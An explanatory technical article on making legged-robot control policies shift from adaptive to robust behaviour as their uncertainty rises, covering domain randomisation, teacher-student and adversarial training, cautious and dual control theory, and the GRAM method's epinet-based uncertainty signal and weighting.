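# Weighting between robust and adaptive behaviour in a learned policy by its uncertainty at deployment

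## What problem does weighting between robust and adaptive behaviour solve?

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. In robotics it is now usually a neural network that takes in joint angles and body tilt and outputs target positions for the motors, perhaps fifty times a second. Engineers mostly train such policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The robot would fall far more often during training than a real machine could survive, so training runs in a physics simulator. Deployment means putting the trained network on the real robot.

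No simulator matches the world exactly, and a policy can cope with the mismatch in two ways. It can be adaptive, estimating its surroundings and fitting its actions to the estimate, or it can be robust, acting in a way that does acceptably even in the worst of many possible surroundings. Weighting between the two means computing a measure of the policy's uncertainty about its surroundings during operation, and reducing the share of adaptive behaviour as that uncertainty rises.

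*GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) trained policies in simulation for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot about the size of a dog, to walk on flat, solid ground with at most 3 kg of added mass on its back. It then tested them on the real robot with 9 kg. The policy trained to adapt never covered the six metres to the goal in five attempts, while the one trained for robustness got there all five times. *GRAM* also retrained both kinds of policy in simulation with added masses of up to 9 kg, and there the adaptive policy did best and the robust one was needlessly cautious. Which policy did better with 9 kg therefore depended on whether training had included that load, so a designer who has to pick one would need to know in advance what the robot will carry.

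### Contexts and returns

The context, written *c*, is the set of properties of the robot and its surroundings that determine how actions change the state. For the Go2 in these experiments, it consisted of ground friction, added mass, the strength of each of the twelve motors and the bias in each joint-angle sensor. These values are known in simulation, because they are set there, but unknown when the robot is deployed.

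The standard description of step-by-step control is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for which state follows which action. A contextual Markov decision process is a family of these, one per context. In the version that matters here the task and its reward stay fixed, and only the probabilities change with *c*. The performance of a policy π in context *c* is its expected return,

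$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big],$$

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation runs over the trajectories that π produces in *c*.

Contexts like those in training are in-distribution, and the rest are out-of-distribution. Ideally, one policy would have a high *J* in every context. But training can only use in-distribution contexts, and methods differ in how they handle the others.

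### Three ways to train for an unknown context

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the methods. Suppose the robot has two gaits. A long stride earns a return of 0.95 unloaded and 0.20 under a heavy load, while a low, wide shuffle earns 0.80 unloaded and 0.70 loaded. The robot carries the load one time in ten.

Domain randomisation draws a new context for each training episode and maximises the average return. A policy that cannot sense the load will settle on the long stride, whose average of 0.875 is higher than the shuffle's 0.79, and it will do badly on every loaded trip. If a quarter of the episodes have the heavy load instead, the shuffle has the higher average, so the robot shuffles even when it carries nothing.

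Training with randomised simulator parameters still works. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 simulator parameters. On the real arm, a policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten trials. With randomisation, a network without memory succeeded in 67% of trials and one with memory in 89%. The network with memory may be adapting as well as averaging, since it can work out the friction from how the puck has been moving.

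Choosing how widely to randomise is harder. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that narrow randomisation often improved performance around the nominal conditions, but that broadening it further could reduce the gain. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that randomisation protects a policy in conditions within or near the training variations, but guarantees nothing beyond them.

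Teacher-student training goes after the 0.925 that the robot could earn by striding when unloaded and shuffling when loaded. It works in two stages. First a teacher policy learns in simulation with the true context as an input. An encoder *f* compresses the context into a latent feature, a short vector, and the policy acts on this vector together with the current state. Then a student network φ learns to produce the same vector from *h*, the recent history of states and actions, which the real robot does have. Its loss is the average squared distance between the teacher's vector and the student's guess:

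$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert f(c_t) - \phi(h_t)\rVert^{2}\,\right].$$

The average runs over training contexts and over trajectories that the student itself generates, so that it also learns from its own imperfect walking.

Two systems established this pattern for legged robots. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) used a teacher because direct reinforcement learning on rough terrain had failed within any reasonable training time. The student matched both the teacher's actions and its latent feature, and it walked through mud, snow and rubble after training only on rigid simulated ground. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) compressed seventeen context values into eight, which it re-estimated ten times a second from the last half-second of movement. In simulated tests with ranges slightly wider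 than the training ranges, the adaptive policy succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 76.2% for a teacher-like policy given the true context and 62.4% for a domain-randomised policy with no estimate of the context. Kumar, Fu and colleagues attributed the last result to a "very conservative policy".

Robust training chooses the policy π that maximises the worst-case return, min over *c* of *J*(π, *c*), instead of the average. In the invented example, the result is the shuffle, whose return is never below 0.70. This choice loses 0.15 of return on the nine trips in ten that carry no load.

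Nobody can search all contexts for the worst one, so a common substitute is a learned adversary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) reasoned that a modelling error acts on a robot much like an extra force. Unexpected friction, for example, pushes against the direction of motion. They trained a second policy to apply such forces, rewarded it with the negative of the first policy's reward, and alternated between improving the two policies. The force available to the adversary sets the degree of caution. With zero force this is ordinary training, but if the adversary has enough force to always prevent the task, training produces nothing useful.

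### Where adaptation and robustness break down

The student network in an adaptive policy is trained only on histories from training contexts. Given the history of a robot sagging under 9 kg, it still outputs a latent feature, but the loss above never constrained its output for such a history. The policy has no way to abstain, so it acts on this feature exactly as it would on a good estimate. If the next step is a bad one, the following half-second of history probably looks even less like the training data.

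An adaptive policy can keep working beyond its training range, though. Kumar and colleagues trained with payloads of up to 6 kg, but their real robot, which weighs about 12 kg, carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate. Lee and colleagues' robot still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg payload, a kind of load absent from their simulation. The Go2 failed all five trials at 9 kg, which suggests that the margin varies a great deal between systems. Both earlier systems trained on uneven terrain and the Go2 policies only on flat ground, which may explain part of the gap. The training range alone is therefore a poor guide to when the adaptive policy stops being reliable.

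Robust policies are slower and less precise on familiar ground because they keep guarding against pushes, most of which never come. This caution can also make them fail: in the harder trials on the Go2, the robust policy's few failures happened because its wide, conservative gait left the robot stuck. Robust training also doesn't make a policy safe in general. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used a learned attacker to find sequences of small disturbances that made even state-of-the-art robust walking controllers fail badly.

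There is evidence that robustness does not always reduce performance. The adversarially trained policies of Pinto and colleagues beat their baseline on four simulated walking and swimming tasks even with no disturbance present. But the baseline could not adapt, so the comparison does not show how a robust policy performs against an adaptive one. Stronger evidence comes from Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. They disturbed a simulated humanoid's joints with torques from randomly drawn neural networks, and their policy also encodes its recent history. Under the conditions on which a domain-randomised policy had trained, theirs succeeded in 99.7% of runs and the domain-randomised policy in 94.1%. With the ranges widened by a tenth, the rates were 98.4% and 89.5%. The tests detected no loss of performance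 from robustness. The policy's robustness did have limits, since with springy joints that training had never included, the humanoid walked at 0.36 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s.

Caution can also make performance worse when the model is wrong. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) compared ways of ranking candidate plans across several randomised simulators, in a task of pushing a block into place. Ranking plans by their worst outcome generally gave the poorest results, which deteriorated further as the number of simulators grew. The study tested a planner, not a learned policy, but it gives reason not to assume that the pessimistic option is the safe one.

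So the trade-off is a strong tendency in the methods that people commonly use, and better training can shrink it.

### Setting the balance while the robot runs

Fixing a compromise between robust and adaptive behaviour in advance can reduce performance, because the policy may be prepared for the wrong amount of change. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this loss for policies that learn a new task from a few attempts. They use robustness to mean readiness for a wider set of tasks, which slows learning on each, rather than caution in the ordinary sense. In a simplified goal-reaching problem, they proved that preparing for the wrong amount of change can reduce performance by at least an amount proportional to *k* + 1/*k* − 2, where *k* compares the change prepared for with the change that occurs. The expression is zero when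 the two match (*k* = 1) and grows in both directions. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, similarly argue that any level of caution chosen beforehand for a walking robot is likely to be wrong, because nobody knows the deployment environment.

Both groups therefore train several policies and choose among them by trying them out. Zeng and Dixit's quadruped needed up to two minutes of walking to do this, which is acceptable for a long hike across one kind of terrain but too slow for a robot that has just stepped onto ice. An uncertainty signal is a number computed during operation that is meant to rise when the policy's estimates become unreliable. In principle, it could react within a fraction of a second, before anything has gone wrong.

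What such a signal should measure depends on the source of the uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data could reduce it. The 9 kg load is an example, and adding heavy loads to the training removed the problem. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or from information missing in the observations, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a moderately heavy load and slightly weak motors might produce the same sag at the knees over half a second, and the policy then could not distinguish them even if both were familiar from training.

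Epistemic uncertainty is the more direct signal for choosing between adaptive and robust behaviour, because it is high on inputs for which training never shaped the latent feature. Aleatoric uncertainty can matter too, if the policy confuses contexts that require different actions. But a signal that mixes the two would also make the robot cautious in situations that it has met many times in training and handles well.

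The proposal is to turn the uncertainty signal into a weight α that falls from 1 (fully adaptive behaviour) to 0 (fully robust behaviour) as the signal rises. GRAM does this inside a single network by moving the latent feature towards a vector reserved for robust behaviour. Other designs mix the actions of two separate controllers or switch between them.

Training a policy so broadly that little remains unfamiliar is a serious alternative to weighting. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on a huge variety of randomly generated robots and gave it a memory of up to about 18 seconds, compared with a few hundred milliseconds in earlier walking policies. On ten simulated robots not seen in training, it covered 96% of the distance to the goal on average, against 99% for policies trained on each robot specifically. A recurrent network with the same training reached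 only 37%, so breadth alone was not enough. The policy also did better when it had several seconds to adjust, and in extreme cases it improved by falling and trying again. A robot carrying a fragile load may have neither the time to adjust nor a second try, and weighting could help most there. It would help only if the uncertainty signal rises before the robot falls and the robust behaviour is the better one at that moment.

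## Why should a controller act more cautiously when it is uncertain, and by how much?

In the simplest control problem with an unknown context, the best weight on adaptive behaviour has an exact formula. Suppose that an action *u*, a single number, produces the output

$$y = bu + e,$$

where *e* is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The gain *b* is the strength of the action's effect, such as how far a vehicle turns for each degree of steering, and it is the whole context here. The controller does not know *b*. It has an estimate *m*, and a variance *P* that measures how far *b* is likely to be from *m*. The aim is to bring *y* close to a target *r*, and the cost is the squared error.

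If *m* were exactly right, the best action would be *r*/*m*. Otherwise, the expected cost of an action *u* is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-r)^2\right] = (mu - r)^2 + Pu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The first term is the average miss. The second is the extra spread from the uncertain gain, which grows with the size of the action because the action multiplies *b*. No action can change the third. Setting the derivative to zero gives

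$$u = \frac{mr}{m^2 + P} = \alpha\,\frac{r}{m}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + P/m^2}.$$

The controller should therefore take the action that would be right if the gain were exactly *m*, multiplied by α. The value of α depends only on the uncertainty relative to the estimate. With a standard deviation of 1, an estimated gain of 10 gives α = 0.99 and an estimated gain of 1 gives α = 0.5.

The table shows the expected squared error, leaving out the noise, when *m* and *r* are both 1.

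| *P* | α | Error with action α*r*/*m* | Error with full action *r*/*m* | Error with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |

Once *P* exceeds *m*², the full action is worse than doing nothing. The noise variance σ² does not affect α. For this single step, it also does not matter whether the uncertainty about *b* is epistemic (from a lack of data) or aleatoric (from randomness). If *b* took a new random value at every step, so that more data could not help, the same α would still be best.

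The result is well known in economics. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied how a policymaker should act when unsure what effect the action will have. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, sets out the model, in which a policymaker such as a central bank sees a shock and tries to offset it with an instrument of uncertain strength. The best response is the formula above with the shock in place of *r*, so the bank should offset only part of the shock. Control engineers call the same rule cautious control. Åström (1987), in *Adaptive Control*, derives it for a system whose output accumulates the effects of past actions.

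### Acting as if the estimate were true

Certainty equivalence means acting on an estimate as if it were true. Here, the resulting action is *r*/*m*, which corresponds to α = 1. Teacher-student policies treat their latent feature in much the same way.

Certainty equivalence is optimal for one important class of problems. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, recall the classic case of a linear system with known parameters, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, in which the controller can only estimate the current state. To see why, change the example to *y* = *x* + *bu*, where *b* is known and the starting point *x* is uncertain. The variance of *x* then adds the same amount to the cost of every action, so it does not affect which action is best. Caution helps in the original example because the uncertain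 quantity multiplies the action.

Ritschel (2026) points out in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* that when the parameters themselves are uncertain, certainty equivalence is an assumption engineers make for convenience. The assumption is often harmless. Noise aside, the expected squared error of the full action is 1/α times that of the cautious one, so a standard deviation of 10% of the estimate makes the error only 1% larger. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (2019) cites a related proof for controllers that learn a linear system while running it. The proof shows that if uncertainty is small enough for the certainty-equivalent controller to keep the system stable, its accumulated loss grows at nearly the slowest possible rate.

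Certainty-equivalent controllers have trouble when uncertainty is large. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that they often overshoot badly at the start of operation or after the parameters change. Stepping onto ice changes the parameters for a walking robot.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured the benefit of caution by simulating seven versions of a two-step problem with an unknown gain, running each controller 10,000 times. In one version, the certainty-equivalence controller started with an action of 5.30 and had an average cost of 17.18. A cautious controller, which allowed for its uncertainty but did not plan to reduce it, started with 2.69 and had an average cost of 12.53. The lowest average cost they found for any first action was 12.50. In six of the seven versions,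 the cautious controller's cost was within 5% of the lowest found for that version.

### When caution prevents learning

In the remaining version the estimated gain was zero, so the action was as likely to lower the output as to raise it. The cautious controller did nothing at the first step, so it learned nothing about the gain to use at the second. Its average cost was 24.10, compared with 18.70 for a controller that acted at the first step partly to learn the gain, and 17.60 for the optimum.

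Small actions are uninformative because noise hides their effects. If the noise has variance 1 and the beliefs are Gaussian, observing the result of an action *u* reduces the variance of the gain from *P* to *P*/(1 + *Pu*²). In the last row of the table, where *P* is 4, the full action of 1 would reduce the variance to 0.8, while the cautious action of 0.2 reduces it only to 3.45. A more uncertain controller therefore does less and learns more slowly.

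Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon, and Wittenmark (1971) wrote a report on it. It is worst when the gain drifts, because uncertainty then builds up between observations while the controller does too little to reduce it. Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters, but not time-varying systems in general.

The remedy is dual control, a term the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum introduced in the early 1960s. An action both moves the system and produces data for later decisions. An optimal controller accounts for both effects, so it sometimes probes, accepting a worse result now for a better estimate later. To find the optimal action, the designer treats the belief (*m*, *P*) as part of the state and works backwards from the last step. The cautious formula is optimal at that step because no later decision can use the new data.

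For earlier steps, the calculation soon becomes intractable. Klenske and Hennig show that even a two-step problem with one unknown gain has no closed-form solution. When they estimated the expected cost by sampling, it was lowest at two control inputs, one positive and one negative, so acting in either direction was better than doing nothing. Åström describes a numerical solution for a longer horizon. It stays close to the cautious rule when the output is far from its target, but takes larger actions when the error is moderate and the estimate is poor. In his simulation, this controller handled a gain that varied tenfold and changed sign with little difficulty.

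Practical designs approximate this by forcing a minimum size of action, adding a small test signal, or rewarding better estimates. Ritschel gives a version of the last approach that, for a single unknown gain, reduces to

$$u = \frac{r}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - \rho P/m^2}.$$

Setting ρ = −1 gives the cautious rule and ρ = 0 gives certainty equivalence. A positive ρ gives an action larger than *r*/*m*, at least while ρ*P* is below *m*². With *m* = *P* = 1 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the action is twice the certainty-equivalent one. A weight α between 0 and 1 cannot produce an action larger than *r*/*m*.

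A trained walking policy's network no longer changes, but the policy still estimates the context from the robot's recent movement, so it could show a milder form of turn-off. If a robust gait never pushes hard enough to reveal how much grip the ground has, the uncertainty may stay high and the robot may keep shuffling when it could take longer strides. Complete turn-off is less likely because a robot that keeps walking produces some data with every step.

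### When uncertainty calls for a stronger action

Suppose now that the controller knows the effect of its action but not how long a disturbance will last. The output starts at a distance of 1 from the target. An action *u* removes *u* of this distance and costs 2*u*². The remainder, 1 − *u*, incurs a squared-error cost. An unknown persistence factor with mean 1 and variance *V* then multiplies the remainder, and the squared error counts again. The expected cost is

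$$(1-u)^2 + (1+V)(1-u)^2 + 2u^2,$$

and the best action is *u* = (2 + *V*)/(4 + *V*). For *V* = 0, 1 and 4, this is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, so the action grows with uncertainty. The unknown factor multiplies whatever the controller leaves uncorrected, and a stronger correction leaves less for it to multiply.

Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, derived this in a model of government spending. Uncertainty about the effect of spending weakened the best response, uncertainty about the persistence of a shortfall in national income strengthened it, and additive noise left it unchanged. The strengthening occurs only if the action is penalised, because without a penalty the best action would already remove the whole deviation. Shupp also found exceptions to the weakening. In a model of wage controls, uncertainty about their effect could make the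 best response either weaker or stronger, depending on which plausible value was chosen for one term in the loss function.

Uncertainty can sometimes call for a stronger response, and inflation is the best-known case. Söderström showed in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) that a central bank unsure how persistent inflation is may do best to react more aggressively, because this reduces uncertainty about future inflation. In the same model, uncertainty about the other parameters dampened the response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the persistence result to work by Craine in 1979 and lists Söderström's paper among several later confirmations in more complex models.

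The first formula is thus a special case of weighting in which the robust action is zero: *u* = α(*r*/*m*) + (1 − α)·0. Zero is a sensible choice for a central bank that can wait. But a legged robot that has begun to tip over will fall if its motors do nothing, and an unknown load may make it tip faster, so a weak correction could be more dangerous than a strong one. Shrinking the adaptive action is therefore not enough to make such a robot robust. Partly for this reason, GRAM trains the robust behaviour separately, and the weight only has to set the share of each behaviour.

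### Averaging over a belief or guarding against the worst case

The cautious formula minimises the average cost over a belief about *b*, whereas robust training minimises the worst cost. The two can give very different actions in the same problem. Barlevy solved Brainard's model for a policymaker who knows only that the gain lies between two values. For any action, the largest error then occurs at one end of this range. If both ends are positive, the best policy is to divide the target by the midpoint of the range, which makes the errors at the two ends equal. If the range includes zero or negative gains, the best policy is to do nothing.

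For a range centred on the estimate *m* = 1, the worst-case rule therefore takes the full action when the range is 0.1 to 1.9, and no action when it is −0.1 to 2.1. The weight α stays at 1 as the range widens and then drops straight to 0, whereas averaging reduces it smoothly. Barlevy sees this jump as letting a minor consideration control the decision. Close to the threshold, acting and not acting have almost the same worst case, but they differ greatly for most other gains in the range.

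A weight that falls gradually with uncertainty therefore amounts to averaging over a belief, even when the robust action is not zero. Suppose that the adaptive action is right with probability *q*, that the robust action is right otherwise, and that the loss is the squared distance from the right action. The best choice is then *q* times the adaptive action plus 1 − *q* times the robust one, so α = *q*. Fusing two Gaussian distributions over actions gives a similar average, while some methods instead fit the weight to observed errors. Such a design guards against the worst case only through how the robust behaviour was trained.

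A serious weakness of averaging is that it needs probabilities. Barlevy reports the argument that policymakers who do not understand their environment well enough to model it can hardly assign exact probabilities to the possible models. Critics of the worst-case approach reply that it can let extremely unlikely models determine the policy. Barlevy thinks no single criterion is right without objective probabilities. The worst-case rule needs less information, but its range still has to contain the true gain.

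This matters most for a policy in out-of-distribution conditions, where the estimated variance may be far too small. In the example with *m* = *r* = 1, suppose the true variance is 4 but the controller uses 0.25. It then sets α to 0.8 instead of 0.2, and its expected squared error before noise is 2.6, compared with 1 if it did nothing.

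## How does a learned weight work inside a single policy?

GRAM stores adaptive and robust behaviour in one neural network and moves between them by changing one of the network's inputs. Queeney and colleagues posted the design in December 2024, published it in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, and presented it at the robotics conference ICRA 2026.

GRAM builds on the teacher-student policy, in which a student network estimates the teacher's latent feature, *f*(*c*), from recent movement. In GRAM, this feature is a vector of eight numbers, with the zero vector reserved for robust behaviour. The student produces several estimates of the feature, and GRAM uses their disagreement as the uncertainty signal. As the disagreement grows, the weight α moves the estimate towards the zero vector.

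### From recent movement to an uncertainty signal

Fifty times a second, the student receives the history *h* of the last 16 steps, about a third of a second of movement. The student has two parts, a base network and an epinet, which is a small network with a random input. Their outputs add up:

$$\phi(h, \xi) = \phi_{\text{base}}(h) + \phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde h, \xi).$$

The random input ξ is eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The epinet's other input, *h̃*, combines the history with the values in the base network's last hidden layer. The epinet has two hidden layers of 16 units each, while the base network has layers of 512, 256 and 128 units.

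For each history, GRAM draws eight values of ξ and so obtains eight estimates of the latent feature. The base network's output is the same for all eight, so the robot has to compute it only once. The mean of the estimates is the student's best guess, and their total variance is the uncertainty signal *s*:

$$\mu(h) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\phi(h,\xi_i), \qquad s(h) = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lVert \phi(h,\xi_i) - \mu(h)\rVert^2.$$

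Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent feature has only two values and is sampled three times. If the samples are (0.9, −0.5), (1.0, −0.4) and (1.1, −0.6), their mean is (1.0, −0.5). Each value has a variance of 0.01, so *s* is 0.02. The samples (0.6, −0.5), (1.0, −0.2) and (1.4, −0.8) have the same mean, but their variances are 0.16 and 0.09, so *s* is 0.25. An ordinary student network would output (1.0, −0.5) in both cases, so the policy could not tell them apart.

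### Why the samples disagree on unfamiliar movement

GRAM averages the usual student loss over the random input as well as over training histories. For a single history, the average over ξ splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\lVert f(c) - \phi(h,\xi)\rVert^2\right] = \lVert f(c) - \bar\mu(h)\rVert^2 + v(h).$$

Here μ̄ and *v* are the mean and total variance over all possible values of ξ, both of which the robot approximates with eight samples. Training therefore pushes the mean towards the teacher's answer and the variance towards zero.

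This would be useless if the epinet could reach zero variance by outputting zero for every history, familiar or not. A fixed random network rules out that shortcut. In the first version of the paper, Queeney and colleagues give the epinet as

$$\phi_{\text{epi}}(\tilde h,\xi) = \left(L(\tilde h,\xi) - P(\tilde h,\xi)\right)^{\top}\xi,$$

where *L* and *P* are small networks with the same architecture, each of which outputs an eight-by-eight matrix. Training adjusts *L*, but *P* keeps its random starting weights forever. The base network cannot cancel *P*, because it does not receive ξ. The samples agree on a history only if *L* has learned to copy *P* there, and training gives it a reason to do so only on training histories.

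For example, suppose that a history is just two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that ξ and the latent feature are single numbers. Let *P* compute *x*₁ + *x*₂, and let *L* compute *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights starting at zero. In every training history, *x*₂ is zero. Training moves *w*₁ to 1, so *L* matches *P* on every training history and the samples agree. Training leaves *w*₂ at zero because changing it has no effect when *x*₂ is zero. For a new history with *x*₂ = 2, *L* falls short of *P* by 2, the epinet outputs −2ξ, and the variance is 4.

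The same example shows how the signal can fail. Suppose *x*₁ never exceeded 1 in training and now equals 100. The copy still matches the base network perfectly, so the samples agree completely, although the base network may be badly wrong that far from its data. Real networks are not linear, so their copies seldom match them this well outside the training data, but the disagreement is still not guaranteed to grow with distance from that data.

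Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) introduced fixed random functions to reinforcement learning in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an ensemble, a set of separate networks for the same task, and added a different fixed random network to each member. One reason was that an ordinary ensemble that has never seen a reward may learn to predict zero reward everywhere. With the random networks added, the members still agree on the training data, but elsewhere their predictions depend on how the trained and fixed networks happen to generalise.

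Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, replaced the ensemble with a single epinet, whose random input acts as a choice of ensemble member. They judged it by joint predictions, which cover several images at once and so can distinguish an ambiguous image from a lack of training data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. A later paper that uses the method, *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025), calls frozen networks like *P* a key design component, because the training loss encourages lower uncertainty only near the training data.

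### What the signal leaves out

Disagreement among the samples mostly reflects a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty), not information missing from the history (aleatoric uncertainty). If a moderately heavy load and slightly weak motors produce exactly the same movement, the teacher assigns them different latent features, but the student receives the same history for both. Its loss is smallest when every sample equals the average of the two features, so the samples don't disagree. GRAM then relies fully on a context that may lie between the two real ones. This is harmless if one gait suits both contexts, but otherwise the weight offers no protection.

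The size of *s* also has no natural meaning. It does not estimate how far the latent feature is from the truth, because GRAM's published loss lacks two features that such an estimate would rely on. Osband and colleagues proved that, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, an epinet's samples come to match the exact Bayesian distribution as the number of random inputs grows. Their proof relies on a training loss that shifts each target by a noise term depending on ξ and penalises large weights, and GRAM's loss does neither. A different random draw of *P* would give different values of *s* for the same histories, so *s* is meaningful only in comparison with its values under training conditions.

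An epinet may also fail to detect some unfamiliar inputs. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier with an epinet on photographs that belonged to none of its training classes. The classifier's confidence scores hardly distinguished these photographs from familiar ones, although they did so slightly better than an ensemble's. The scores average over the epinet's samples instead of measuring how much the samples differ, so the result does not directly test GRAM's signal. It does show that an epinet trained in the standard way can be overconfident on inputs far from its training data.

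### From the signal to the policy's input

GRAM turns the signal into a weight and uses it to average the student's estimate with the robust latent feature *z*_rob:

$$\alpha = e^{-\beta \max(s-\delta,\,0)}, \qquad z = \alpha\,\mu(h) + (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{rob}}.$$

When *s* is at or below the threshold δ, α is 1 and the policy behaves like an ordinary teacher-student policy. Above δ, α falls exponentially at a rate set by β. Since *z*_rob is the zero vector, the second formula reduces to *z* = αμ(*h*), so the weight shrinks the estimate.

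Unlike cautious control, which shrinks the action itself, GRAM shrinks an input to the policy. When the latent feature is zero, the Go2 still walks, using whatever gait the policy learned for that input during training. GRAM also ignores uncertainty up to δ, while the cautious formula responds to any uncertainty, however small.

Queeney and colleagues compare the average to a Bayesian one, with *z*_rob as the prior, μ as the estimate from data, and α as the strength of the evidence. The comparison gives a reason to average, but it does not determine the exponential curve, which is a design choice rather than the solution to an optimisation problem like Brainard's.

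Zero is a convenient choice for *z*_rob because a newly initialised encoder gives every context a latent feature close to zero. Reinforcement learning then moves the features of particular contexts away from zero where this earns more reward. Shrinking the estimate at deployment reverses this movement. However, a half-shrunk vector is not guaranteed to produce behaviour halfway between the two gaits, which matters when comparing mixing with switching.

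### Training both behaviours together

Training uses reinforcement learning for the policy, then supervised learning for the student. In the first version of the paper, the reinforcement learning stage used 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and updated the policy 10,000 times. Each robot took 24 steps, about half a second of walking, between updates. In total, the robots walked for about 228 simulated days, which took about two hours on a workstation with one graphics card.

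Before each update, the program assigns every simulated robot to adaptive or robust training. In adaptive training, the policy receives the teacher's latent feature *f*(*c*) and walks under ordinary randomised conditions. In robust training, it receives the zero vector, and an adversary pushes the robot sideways, forwards or backwards. The adversary learns which direction does the most harm. It intervenes 5% of the time, and each push changes the robot's velocity by a random amount, up to a maximum that rises from zero to 1 m/s during training. The adversary receives one update for every ten policy updates.

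Both kinds of data update the same policy network, and the training loss is the sum of the two reinforcement learning losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adaptive}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}.$$

The latent feature is the only input that separates the two behaviours. In robust training it carries no information about the context, so the policy has to learn one response to each observation that works in all the training contexts despite the pushes.

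These contexts come from the same ranges as in adaptive training. Robust training therefore never includes more than 3 kg of added mass, and the robust behaviour's performance with 9 kg depends on how well training against pushes prepares the policy for a heavy load. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that GRAM's performance in out-of-distribution contexts (those unlike the training conditions) depends on how well the adversary represents the worst of them, and that GRAM may still fail in extreme ones.

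The simulated robots switch between adaptive and robust training after every update. A full 20-second episode has 1,000 steps, so it can contain about forty alternating stretches of adaptive and robust walking. The robust behaviour therefore often has to start from a position the adaptive gait left the robot in, and vice versa. A sudden fall in α creates the same situation at deployment. This may be why switching made the policy more robust than keeping each robot in one kind of training throughout.

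The supervised stage then trains the base network and the epinet for 5,000 updates. Some simulated robots act on the student's mean estimate and the others on the zero vector. In both cases the student learns to predict *f*(*c*) from the resulting history.

Including the robust gait in this stage should keep the robot from getting stuck in robust behaviour on familiar ground, although Queeney and colleagues do not discuss this effect. If the student trained only on adaptive walking, a brief rise in *s* at deployment would lower α and switch the robot to its robust gait. The student would have no experience of this gait, so the robot's own movements would keep *s* high, and the robot could remain in robust behaviour. When the student trains on both gaits, the robust gait by itself no longer looks unfamiliar.

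The supervised stage leaves out the adversary because it is meant to produce low disagreement in in-distribution contexts, meaning those like the training conditions. A probable side benefit is that the student's training doesn't include hard pushes, so a real one should raise *s* and move the policy towards the behaviour trained against pushes. If the student had trained with the adversary, it might have learned to give confident estimates even during hard pushes.

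Neither training stage uses the weight α. During training, the policy acts on either a full latent feature or zero, and it receives shrunken estimates only at deployment. Engineers can therefore change δ and β later without retraining. But because no reward depends on α, training provides no evidence about whether a particular value makes the robot walk better.

### Setting the thresholds

After training, GRAM collects values of *s* in in-distribution contexts and sets δ to their 90th percentile. It then chooses β so that α is 0.01 at the 99th percentile. If *q*₉₀ and *q*₉₉ are the two percentiles, this means

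$$\delta = q_{90}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 100}{q_{99} - q_{90}} \approx \frac{4.6}{q_{99} - q_{90}}.$$

Suppose that the percentiles are 0.10 and 0.30. Then β is about 23, and the weight takes the following values.

| Signal *s* | Weight α |
|---|---|
| 0.10 or less | 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 |

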